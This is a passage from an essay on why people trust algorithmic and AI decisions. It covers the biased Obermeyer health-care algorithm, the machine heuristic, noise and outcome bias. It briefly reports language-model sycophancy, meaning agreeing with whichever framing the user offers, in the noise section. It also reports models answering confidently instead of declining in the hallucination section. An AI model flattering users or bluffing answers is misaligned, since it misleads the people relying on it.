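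Another example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. From 1936, the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways saw public dams and canals as competition and attacked the Corps' figures, which forced it to spell out its methods. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build the same dam. The president directed that the choice should depend on whether the dam would do more for flood control or irrigation. Each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, the results contradicted each other, and the political fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent such fights, officials moved towards uniform methods.

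A uniform method could have settled the dispute even if it measured the benefits badly. Numbers appeal to officials under suspicion largely because other people can accept a number without trusting the official. The advertising designers who answered their sales colleagues by citing a winning score were in a similar position.

Porter's history explains why numbers persuade people, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. Calculation also let the Corps' opponents question its interest rates and freight forecasts, which would have been difficult if an engineer had simply said that a canal was a good idea. An AdScoreAI score gives colleagues much less to question, because it comes without reasons.

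### From impartiality to trust

Porter's officials used numbers to reassure other people. Many lay users go further and take a machine's impartiality as a reason to trust its decisions themselves. Few of them would set the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People make wrong decisions because of their preferences and prejudices.
2. A machine has neither.
3. So a machine does not go wrong in that way.
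4. So people can trust its decisions.

People make wrong decisions out of prejudice, but also because they don't know enough or have measured something badly. Douglas points out that even a researcher with no stake in the outcome can write down the wrong figure or trust an instrument too much. Suppose a loan office gets 100 decisions wrong in a year, 30 through prejudice and 70 because its figures for applicants' incomes are out of date. A tool without prejudice that used the same figures would still get about 70 wrong.

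A machine has no preferences of its own, but its designers make choices about how it works, and its data can contain patterns that have the same effect as prejudice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) mentions hiring algorithms that predict how supervisors will rate an applicant. If supervisors have been marking women down, such a tool may learn to predict lower ratings for women. Its predictions could be very accurate, because the next supervisor may well mark women down too.

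Whether a machine can "go wrong in that way" depends on what prejudice is. A machine can't be prejudiced if prejudice is a motive, but it can if prejudice is a pattern of decisions that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. The argument is persuasive because machines plainly have no motives, but an applicant whom the tool rejects has more reason to care about the pattern.

Even a tool without prejudice of either kind might be wrong, as the coin-tossing manager shows. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a machine lacking one source of human error is more likely to be right than a person, provided it is no worse in other respects. This may well hold for a young designer working on an advertisement for men in their sixties. But someone has to check whether the machine is worse in other respects, and sometimes it will be. One of Woodruff and colleagues' German participants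 complained of a hiring system that looks only at degrees and languages. Such a system may show no favouritism and still miss what a fairly prejudiced interviewer would notice.

For some decisions, people mostly want impartiality. If two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, there may be no correct answer beyond choosing fairly, and drawing lots could be a good way to do that. But an invoice either is or isn't fraudulent, and a fair procedure can still give the wrong answer.

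### Predicting cost instead of illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that met several of the usual tests of objectivity and still made serious mistakes. American hospitals and insurers used it in the 2010s to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Healthcare Finance News identified the maker as Optum. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

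The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as data on the patients' later health and costs. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but the developers had deliberately left out race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider the programme for them.

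At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

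The algorithm was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Care usually costs more for sicker people because they receive more of it. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons from earlier research, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm accurately predicted this lower spending and therefore gave Black patients lower scores, so they had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score.

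The score predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who compared the algorithm's forecasts with the bills would have found little wrong with it, and this was a normal way to test such tools. The Society of Actuaries had measured accuracy by cost prediction when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms.

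Choosing to predict cost was a value judgment, though not an absurd one, since the programmes were partly meant to save money. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms, again without race, that differed only in what they predicted. The table shows, for the patients each algorithm ranked at or above the 97th percentile, their share of all costs, their share of all active chronic conditions, and the percentage who were Black.

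| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three algorithms predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first algorithm to the last. A hospital could have called any of them objective because each used data and applied one formula to everybody.

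Doctors corrected only a little of the original algorithm's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses instead would have raised the share to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as where a patient received care, so the small correction doesn't show that the doctors believed the scores were objective.

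After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In an experiment, the researchers and the company then tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study came out in 2019, they were still working to build the improvement into a future version of the product. The researchers also offered free help removing bias from other health-care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

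### The case for consistency

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer the machine, because human judges can be very erratic. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses, or the same judge passes different sentences on a Monday and a Wednesday. Such errors need not come from prejudice or ignorance, so the lay argument leaves out what may be a machine's greatest advantage. In an interview for Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman called freedom from noise the main advantage of rules and algorithms, and said that people fail to imagine how much they disagree with one another.

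The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* gives the example of two offenders who should each get five years in prison but get three and seven. The average is right, but each sentence is off by two years. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, which here gives (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. A tool that gave both offenders six years would score 1, which is better than the judges, although each sentence would be a year too long. A tool that gave both eight years would score 9, which is worse. The value of consistency therefore depends on how large the tool's repeated mistake is, and people can't learn that from its consistency.

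This measure also doesn't show whom the mistakes affect. The two judges erred in opposite directions. The health-care algorithm's mistakes mainly affected Black patients, and the manufacturer found the same pattern in its national data.

In a review of *Noise*, the economist Arnold Kling went further than calling for more consistent human judgment. He argued that if reducing noise means asking people to behave more like machines, then machines have the advantage, and lenders should hand loan decisions to computers once they have better data and better statistical analysis of how borrowers behave. That condition is important, and the health-care case suggests another, that someone has chosen the right thing to predict.

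*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein gloss over how AI works when they propose it as a way to remove noise. One difficulty is that some AI tools are less consistent than others. A fixed scoring formula always gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot often doesn't, because, as Bertina and Shakeri explain, it estimates which words are likely to come next and then samples from the possibilities. In Yu and colleagues' study, a public-health worker who asked for vaccine analogies a second time got different ones. Bertina and Shakeri also list sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, as a feature of language models. A clerk who asks whether an invoice looks suspicious and a colleague who asks whether the same invoice looks fine might therefore get different answers.

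Faults are easier to find and correct in a consistent tool. The health-care algorithm applied the same formula to every patient, so Obermeyer and colleagues could measure its bias across nearly 50,000 people and, in an experiment, remove most of it by changing what the algorithm predicted. Correcting a similar bias in thousands of doctors would probably be much harder. But the researchers needed the scores, the inputs and the patients' later health records. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the bias.

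## Experiments on whether people think machines are more objective

People who think a machine has no prejudices may infer, without noticing, that its decisions are right, though this inference is weak. To test whether they do, researchers usually show all participants the same text or decision, tell half that it came from a machine and half that it came from a person, and compare their answers. If nothing else differs, any effect of the label must come from participants' beliefs about machines and people.

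### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State, proposed the machine heuristic in 2008. *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022) explains that people rely on rules of thumb because the internet offers far more information than anyone can assess. When a sign on the screen, which researchers call a cue, shows people that they are dealing with a machine, they think of qualities they associate with machines, such as being objective and having no ideology, and trust the information more. For example, a reader who sees "checked by AI" under a headline may accept the verdict without asking how the AI reached it.

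Some of these associations are negative. In Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence*, Sundar says that the cue makes people apply all their stereotypes about machines, including that they are "cold and unyielding". Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, therefore distinguish two forms of the heuristic. The positive form is the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people. The negative form, which the same person can also hold, is the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments.

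Molina and Sundar studied who applies which form when an automated system moderates online content. Political ideology and fear of AI both mattered, and people who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. P6, the advertising designer who complained about colleagues' preconceived ideas, fits the last pattern. Thinking about machines may also affect how people judge humans. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who had been thinking about AI decisions then judged human decision-makers more harshly.

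In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) ran three surveys with 1,129 people in total to develop a seven-question scale that measures the belief. They also found six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The heuristic combines expertise and fairness, which are different qualities.

### Giving a machine a credit card number

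In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) asked 160 people to book a flight through an online chat agent, which was a machine for some and a human for others. After finding a flight, the agent asked for their credit card details, and the participants reported whether they intended to share them. They also answered five questions about how much they trusted machines.

Participants were more willing to give their details to the machine, but the effect depended on their beliefs. Those who believed strongly that machines are superior were more willing than the others to give their details to the machine agent, but no more willing to give them to the human. Sundar explains in Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* that the type of agent made no difference to people who did not hold this belief.

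Sundar suggests that people trust the machine because it doesn't gossip or plan to steal from them. He points out that this overlooks the people who run the machine, who might do either. He also advises designers that telling users a system runs without human involvement could increase their trust. This could work for a fraudulent website as well as an honest one, and Sundar urges designers to use it ethically.

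The experiment provides limited evidence about decisions at work. Participants did not have to hand over a real card number, and trusting a machine to keep a secret is different from trusting it to be right. For example, a clerk might be willing to enter salaries into a tool but still doubt its arithmetic.

### Two beliefs that cancel out

If people hold both forms of the heuristic, a machine label may raise their trust in one way and lower it in another. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When an AI Says It Is False*, using an experiment with 291 American adults. Participants saw headlines in mock social media posts, with a notice that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had checked them. The notice either cited evidence that contradicted the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation for the verdict.

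On average, participants trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. But they trusted the AI more if the notice made them think of machines as objective and precise, and less if it made them think of machines as lacking human judgment. The notice can have both effects on the same person, and if they are equally strong, they cancel out and average trust doesn't change. Liao argues in Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that this could explain why studies that only ask which fact-checker people trust more keep getting inconsistent results.

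The second thought was more common when the AI claimed to have compared the post with evidence. Participants considered AI good at spotting telltale wording and humans better at piecing evidence together. Sundar thinks they are wrong about the evidence, because AI can sift it from many sources more efficiently than people. So the negative form of the heuristic can also mislead people, by making them distrust a machine on a task it does well.

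Studies of content moderation have had similar results. *When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) reports an experiment in which 676 people trusted AI as much as humans to classify hate speech and suicidal thoughts, depending on which form of the heuristic came to mind. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes a study in which people doubted an AI moderator more than a human one only when it was unclear whether a comment was harassment, and trusted both about equally when the harassment was plain.

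Averages can also hide differences between groups. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), experiments in the United States and United Kingdom in 2020 and 2022 found that AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both.

Wischnewski and Krämer's experiment shows more clearly how much the belief matters. They had 477 people read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany. Humans had written both versions, but the researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had written theirs. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable the article was, and then how much they agreed with four statements about machines, such as that work done by a machine is unbiased.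 The analysis covered the 394 participants who had an opinion on gender-neutral language.

The two groups trusted the article about equally. But the researchers' statistical model shows that the label worked in opposite directions for different readers. In the model, the human author's advantage is

0.95 − 0.22 × (the reader's average agreement with the four statements).

A reader who disagreed completely (a score of 1) would trust the article 0.73 points more if they thought a person had written it, while a reader who agreed completely (a score of 7) would trust it 0.59 points more if they thought an algorithm had. The label makes no difference at a score of about 4.3. The average participant scored 3.79, just below the midpoint, so most can't have firmly believed that machines are objective.

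Readers' own opinions mattered more. Those who agreed with the article's position rated it over a point higher than those who disagreed. Wischnewski and Krämer had expected people to be more open to arguments they disagreed with if the author was an AI, because they would see it as having no agenda. The AI label narrowed the gap between the two groups, but by lowering trust among readers who agreed with the article. Readers who disagreed were no more convinced when the article was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to a journalist.

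The AI label may be losing whatever effect it had. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual tweet attributed to either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Overall, the label made no difference to the ratings. Participants who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the tweet as more credible, objective and accurate, but the label mattered only among the strongest believers, and that finding came from an analysis the researchers added afterwards. They suggest that people now recognise the label without letting it change their judgment. Another possibility is that the questions about machines partly measure how trusting someone is in general.

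### Happy white faces and unhappy Black faces

Believing that a machine is objective could also stop people from seeing evidence that it isn't. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) ran three online experiments with 769 people, using a prototype AI system that recognises emotions in faces. They showed participants examples of the photographs supposedly used to train it. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. A system trained on such photographs may treat race as a sign of mood.

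The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most did not notice any bias. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of photographs. One set reversed the pattern, two each showed only one race, and one had no link between race and emotion. Black participants were more likely to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

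People did notice when the system performed badly, for instance when it misread Black people's expressions but read white people's correctly. Chen says they then ignored the training data and judged the system by its results. But Sundar told Rogers, in *PSU study*, that many of them attributed such errors to a one-time failure.

Sundar blames the machine heuristic. He says participants thought the system was just doing its job of telling happy faces from sad ones, and they did not consider the race of the people in the photographs. But they may have been paying attention to the expressions because the task was about them. If the same photographs had appeared in a training booklet for human interviewers, people might have missed the pattern there too. All the versions involved an AI system, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been more suspicious of a human learner.

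Which explanation is right may not matter much for a lay user at work. The participants missed the problem even with the skewed photographs in front of them, and most employees never see a tool's training data. Telling people what to look for may help, but only if the signs they rely on are accurate. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, users expected a fairer system and trusted it more when they saw signs that the training data or the people who labelled it were racially diverse.

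### Tasks that seem objective

Six experiments in *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) help to explain why people trust machines more for some tasks than for others. They compared tasks that seem objective, because they involve measurable facts, with tasks that seem subjective, because they depend on opinion or intuition. Consumers saw data analysis and giving directions as objective, and considered algorithms better at them than human experts. They thought the opposite about hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

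Castelo and colleagues used real advertisements in one of their experiments, so they measured what people did rather than what they said. When an advertisement offered financial advice, 1.6% of people clicked if the advice came from an algorithm and 1.8% if it came from a person. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5% and 2.1%. Clicking on an advertisement takes very little commitment, but the two field experiments together had over 56,000 participants.

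A task can also seem more or less objective depending on how someone describes it. In another experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. The researchers told some of them that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The difference nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) when participants had first read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions.

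The same approach worked for dating. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that a Facebook advertisement claiming that "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date" drew more clicks than one that only offered an algorithm's advice, although neither description improved the algorithm.

Castelo and colleagues, writing for marketers, recommend describing tasks differently to overcome unjustified scepticism. This is reasonable if the algorithm outperforms people. But a company could sell a poor hiring tool the same way, by calling recruitment a matter of data, and the buyer still wouldn't know whether the tool picks good employees.

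The 2019 experiments came before modern chatbots, which many people now use for tasks that depend on taste or feeling. More recent evidence shows a similar division. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Some read about decisions with human involvement and others about automated AI decisions. Participants trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except in financial investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

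Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to contradict this in *Algorithm appreciation*, where they found that people use advice from an algorithm more than the same kind of advice from a person. They measured how far people moved their own estimates towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears a suggestion of 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

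Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. The Hungarian survey asked people how trustworthy they found a decision, often one that could affect someone's health or career. Logg and colleagues observed how much people used advice when they could still decide for themselves. A manager might let an algorithm's forecast shift their sales estimate and still object to an algorithm choosing whom to hire. People also sometimes act on AI advice they say they distrust, as in the cross-cultural study of moral advice that Everett and colleagues describe.

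Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people answers to medical questions, some written by health professionals and some by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Each participant saw some answers labelled as written by a professional and others labelled as written by AI, regardless of who wrote them. People trusted the answers GPT-4 wrote more than the ones professionals wrote, but they trusted answers labelled as human more than answers labelled as AI. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings.

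So an AI system can gain trust through what it writes but lose some because people know it is an AI. The machine heuristic predicts that the AI label will increase trust, but here the label reduced it. One of the 13 statements in the trust questionnaire was "The information appears to be objective", so the AI's answers may have done well partly because they sounded objective, which a text can do regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true.

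### Unfair offers and two boxes

Most of these experiments asked for opinions or intentions. Two studies from 2026 gave people small sums of real money to gain or lose.

In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) first asked 100 people whether a typical AI or a typical person decides by feeling or by reason, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.35 for AI and 4.33 for people. The researchers then had 626 others play one round of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a dollar and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Every participant received an offer of 10 cents, supposedly from either another participant or an AI.

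Participants accepted an offer of 10 cents 49.2% of the time when it came from the AI and 37.5% of the time when it came from a person. The researchers think people see AI as driven by reason and respond by reasoning more coolly themselves, since 10 cents is better than nothing. But they acknowledge other explanations, such as that people may refuse a low offer to punish whoever made it, and there is less point in punishing a machine.

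At work, an employee might accept an unfavourable decision from an AI tool that they would have challenged from a manager, even if they didn't think the decision was fair or correct. However, just over half the participants refused the AI's offer as well, so the tendency is far from universal.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests whether people treat AI as an authority on their own behaviour. Its experiments, with 1,305 participants, adapt Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about prediction and rational choice. Box A always holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. The participant may take both boxes or only Box B.

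Before choosing, participants learn that an AI has already predicted their choice. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The contents are fixed, and participants don't know the prediction.

| Participant's choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

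Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. In the first experiment, 41% of participants still took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In the second, 45% did so when they read that an AI had made a prediction and 42% when they had also chatted with an AI, compared with 15.3% when the process was random. Depending on the prediction, these choices reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with always taking both boxes.

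Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, even though no AI had made any predictions and the researchers had told them nothing about its accuracy.

Taking only Box B may be reasonable. Some philosophers argue that if a predictor is good enough, choosing only Box B is evidence that the box is full. On this view, if the AI is right with probability *p*, taking only Box B is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and taking both is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Taking only Box B is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. The average participant estimated the AI's accuracy at 62%, which did not justify giving up the dollar even on this reasoning. Some participants will have guessed higher, but those who took one box and those who took both had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy.

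People defer to predictions by human experts as well as by AI. In a third experiment, participants read stories about a job interview, a coupon for mobile data and an application for freelance work. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 26.7% of cases when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the result well either, since people with higher AI literacy were more likely to take only Box B. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, a study of 238 people, found that those who believed AI predictions about their behaviour also tended to believe predictions based on astrology. Some people may be inclined to believe predictions about what they will do, whatever the source.

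### After a mistake

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose trust in an algorithm when it errs, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reported two follow-up experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster, and found that the strength of the aversion varies.

The same belief could produce both the machine heuristic and algorithm aversion, even though they look like opposites. Suppose an accounts clerk thinks there is an 80% chance that an invoice tool never makes mistakes and a 20% chance that it gets one invoice in five wrong. The clerk expects the tool to get 4% of invoices wrong (0.2 × 20%) and prefers it to a colleague who gets 10% wrong. If the tool then makes a mistake, the clerk learns that it isn't flawless, expects it to get 20% wrong, and goes back to the colleague. The colleague could make the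 same mistake without losing the clerk's trust, because the clerk never thought the colleague was perfect.

The clerk's reasoning is sound, but the clerk didn't consider at the start that the tool might make occasional errors. Someone who had expected them would have kept using it. If the tool really gets 5% of invoices wrong, going back to the colleague doubles the number of mistakes.

People may react more strongly to an algorithm's mistakes if they believe it can't learn from them. Vijayakumar and colleagues cite research in which people held this belief. A clerk can expect a colleague who misreads an invoice to be more careful next time, but one error by a tool looks like a permanent fault if the clerk thinks the tool can't improve.

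Some people still trust an AI after seeing it make mistakes. Many of those who saw the face-reading system make biased errors attributed them to a one-time failure, and Kapania and colleagues found forgiving attitudes among AI users in India. In the last of Naito and Shirado's experiments, 201 people played the two-box game five times and saw the result after each round. For some, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing and could see that the AI had been wrong. Fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, but 30.6% still did in the fifth.

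The AI's predictions also became more accurate over the five rounds, from 50.7% to 59.2%, because participants adapted to the AI, which never changed its predictions. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have thought that the AI was learning about the participants.

The experiments on algorithm aversion and on persistent trust don't establish how an employee will react to an AI's mistake. The reaction probably depends largely on whether the mistake is obvious, whether another option is available and what the person believed beforehand. For example, participants could turn to a human forecaster in the forecasting experiments but not in the two-box game.

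### How well the heuristic explains trust at work

The machine heuristic explains well how the advertising designers P6 and P3 praised AdScoreAI's objectivity. But both had used the tool for years and worked under deadlines and rules. In most of the experiments, participants spent a few minutes with a label on a screen. Their jobs were not at stake, and they usually could not find out whether the machine was right.

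The experiments also compare people who think they are dealing with a machine to people who think they are dealing with a human. Everyone at the advertising company knows that AdScoreAI is a machine, so this knowledge can't explain why P6 trusts the scores and P5 does not. The difference could come from how strongly each of them believes that machines are objective, but it could also come from P5's experience with the early version of the tool or P5's confidence as a designer.

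Evidence about the belief itself has a further weakness. Wischnewski and Krämer asked participants whether machines do accurate work, and whether an article supposedly written by a machine was accurate. Both questions were about accuracy, so it isn't surprising that the answers were correlated. They also asked about machines after participants had read the article, so liking the article may have made participants more positive about machines. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their study, which asked players about the proposer's reasoning after the players had accepted or refused its offer.

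The heuristic is probably most useful for explaining first impressions, when users have little else to go on. These impressions may last longer than the brief experiments suggest. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people form general expectations of an AI system that handles several tasks, and are slow to revise them. People decided whether to rely on the system mainly by what they believed about it rather than how well it had performed. An employee who has seen a chatbot summarise documents well might therefore trust it too readily with a contract.

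A firm could test the heuristic more directly by giving new employees the seven questions about machines before they first use a tool. Some months later, it could insert a few wrong outputs into their work, with safeguards to prevent harm, and record who accepts them. If employees who held the heuristic strongly accepted more of these errors than equally skilled and busy colleagues, the heuristic would explain part of the firm's overreliance on AI. If both groups accepted similar numbers, experience with the tool or the demands of the job would probably matter more than employees' initial beliefs about machines.

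## Whether good results show that a tool can be trusted

An employee who has used a tool for months need not rely on a general belief about machines, because they have seen what the tool delivers. But people who say that a tool "delivers results" may mean any of four things:

- An output appears. The tool answers the question or fills in the form.
- The output is usable and saves time.
- Things turn out well afterwards. The client is pleased, or the new employee settles in.
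- The decision is correct.

Suppose a tool reads an invoice and approves it for payment, although it duplicates one the firm paid in March. The clerk can enter the approval in the accounts in seconds. The supplier gets the money, nobody complains, and the accounts close on time. The firm has paid the same bill twice, but the supplier may be slow to report it.

A tool's reliability is how often its decisions are correct, so only their correctness is direct evidence of it. Saving time is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of reliability, because the tool saves the clerk as much time when it approves the duplicate invoice as when it approves a genuine one. A good outcome is better evidence, since wrong decisions often cause trouble sooner or later. How much better depends on how soon the trouble comes and whether anyone would notice it.

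### Answers from models that don't know

Chatbots can write a fluent answer even when they don't have the facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how often they do this. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Their test has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. A model can answer a question or respond that it doesn't know.

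Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

The rates differed greatly between models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

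A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily know more. The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Together, these figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Share of full answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
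| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |

Opus 5.5 answered about 20 more questions than Carbon and got more right, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. Someone who counted every answer as a result would put Opus 5.5 well ahead. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might do better with Carbon.

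Office workers should not expect a chatbot to be wrong this often, because the questions are hard and in October the firm removed those that had become too easy. The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A lay user who learned in the summer that OpenAI's models almost always guess would have been out of date by the autumn, and could not have noticed this from the answers.

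### Why results count for so much with machines

People seem to give results particular weight when they judge a machine. Hidalgo's *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* sums up the experiments in his 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines* with the rule that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." He and his co-authors asked over 6,000 Americans to react to short scenarios. Half read only about people, and the other half only about machines that did the same things.

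In one scenario, either a person or a machine handled the emergency response to a tsunami. When the evacuation failed, participants rated the person's action positively and the machine's negatively, and said they would hire the person but not the machine. People can still credit a person for trying to save the town, but they don't credit a machine for trying, so they judge it by the failure.

Under the rule, people judge a machine less harshly than a person when a bad intention would make an act worse. Participants judged biased screening of job applicants slightly more harshly when a person did it than when a machine did. People might therefore judge a hiring tool less harshly than a manager for the same bias.

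These participants judged imaginary cases, many about physical harm, rather than a tool they used every day. But the rule would make sense in an office. A manager who knows a colleague is careful has a reason to trust the colleague's next report even after a bad one. Lay users can't credit a tool with being careful, so they have to judge it by its results.

Results can mislead people even when they know everything relevant about how someone made a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation.

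The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had faced the same odds both times. Over all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Other participants were more willing to let someone decide for them if that person's decision had turned out well, which comes close to trusting that person. The participants Baron and Hershey asked about it thought they should not consider the outcome, but they did.

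Because the same students rated both versions of each case, many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues changed that part of the design when they repeated the experiment with 692 people, and found the effect again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Outcome bias means giving outcomes more weight than they deserve, but Baron and Hershey also explain when outcomes deserve some weight. Drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps someone learn its proportion of red cards, unless they already know it is an ordinary deck and put each card back. The students already knew the odds of the operation, so its outcome taught them nothing about those odds. A lay user doesn't know how reliable a new AI tool is, so it is reasonable for them to learn from its results.

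Workers need a series of results to judge a tool, since one good outcome may be luck. Baron and Hershey quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision made under uncertainty is "a bet". If a tool puts an applicant's risk of default at 5% and the bank lends, a default doesn't show that the tool was wrong. The bank would have to look at many loans with that rating and see whether about 50 in every 1,000 default.

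People also look harder at failures than at successes. As Baron and Hershey observe, governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A firm will investigate a missing payment but probably not the duplicate invoice, which everyone counts as a success.

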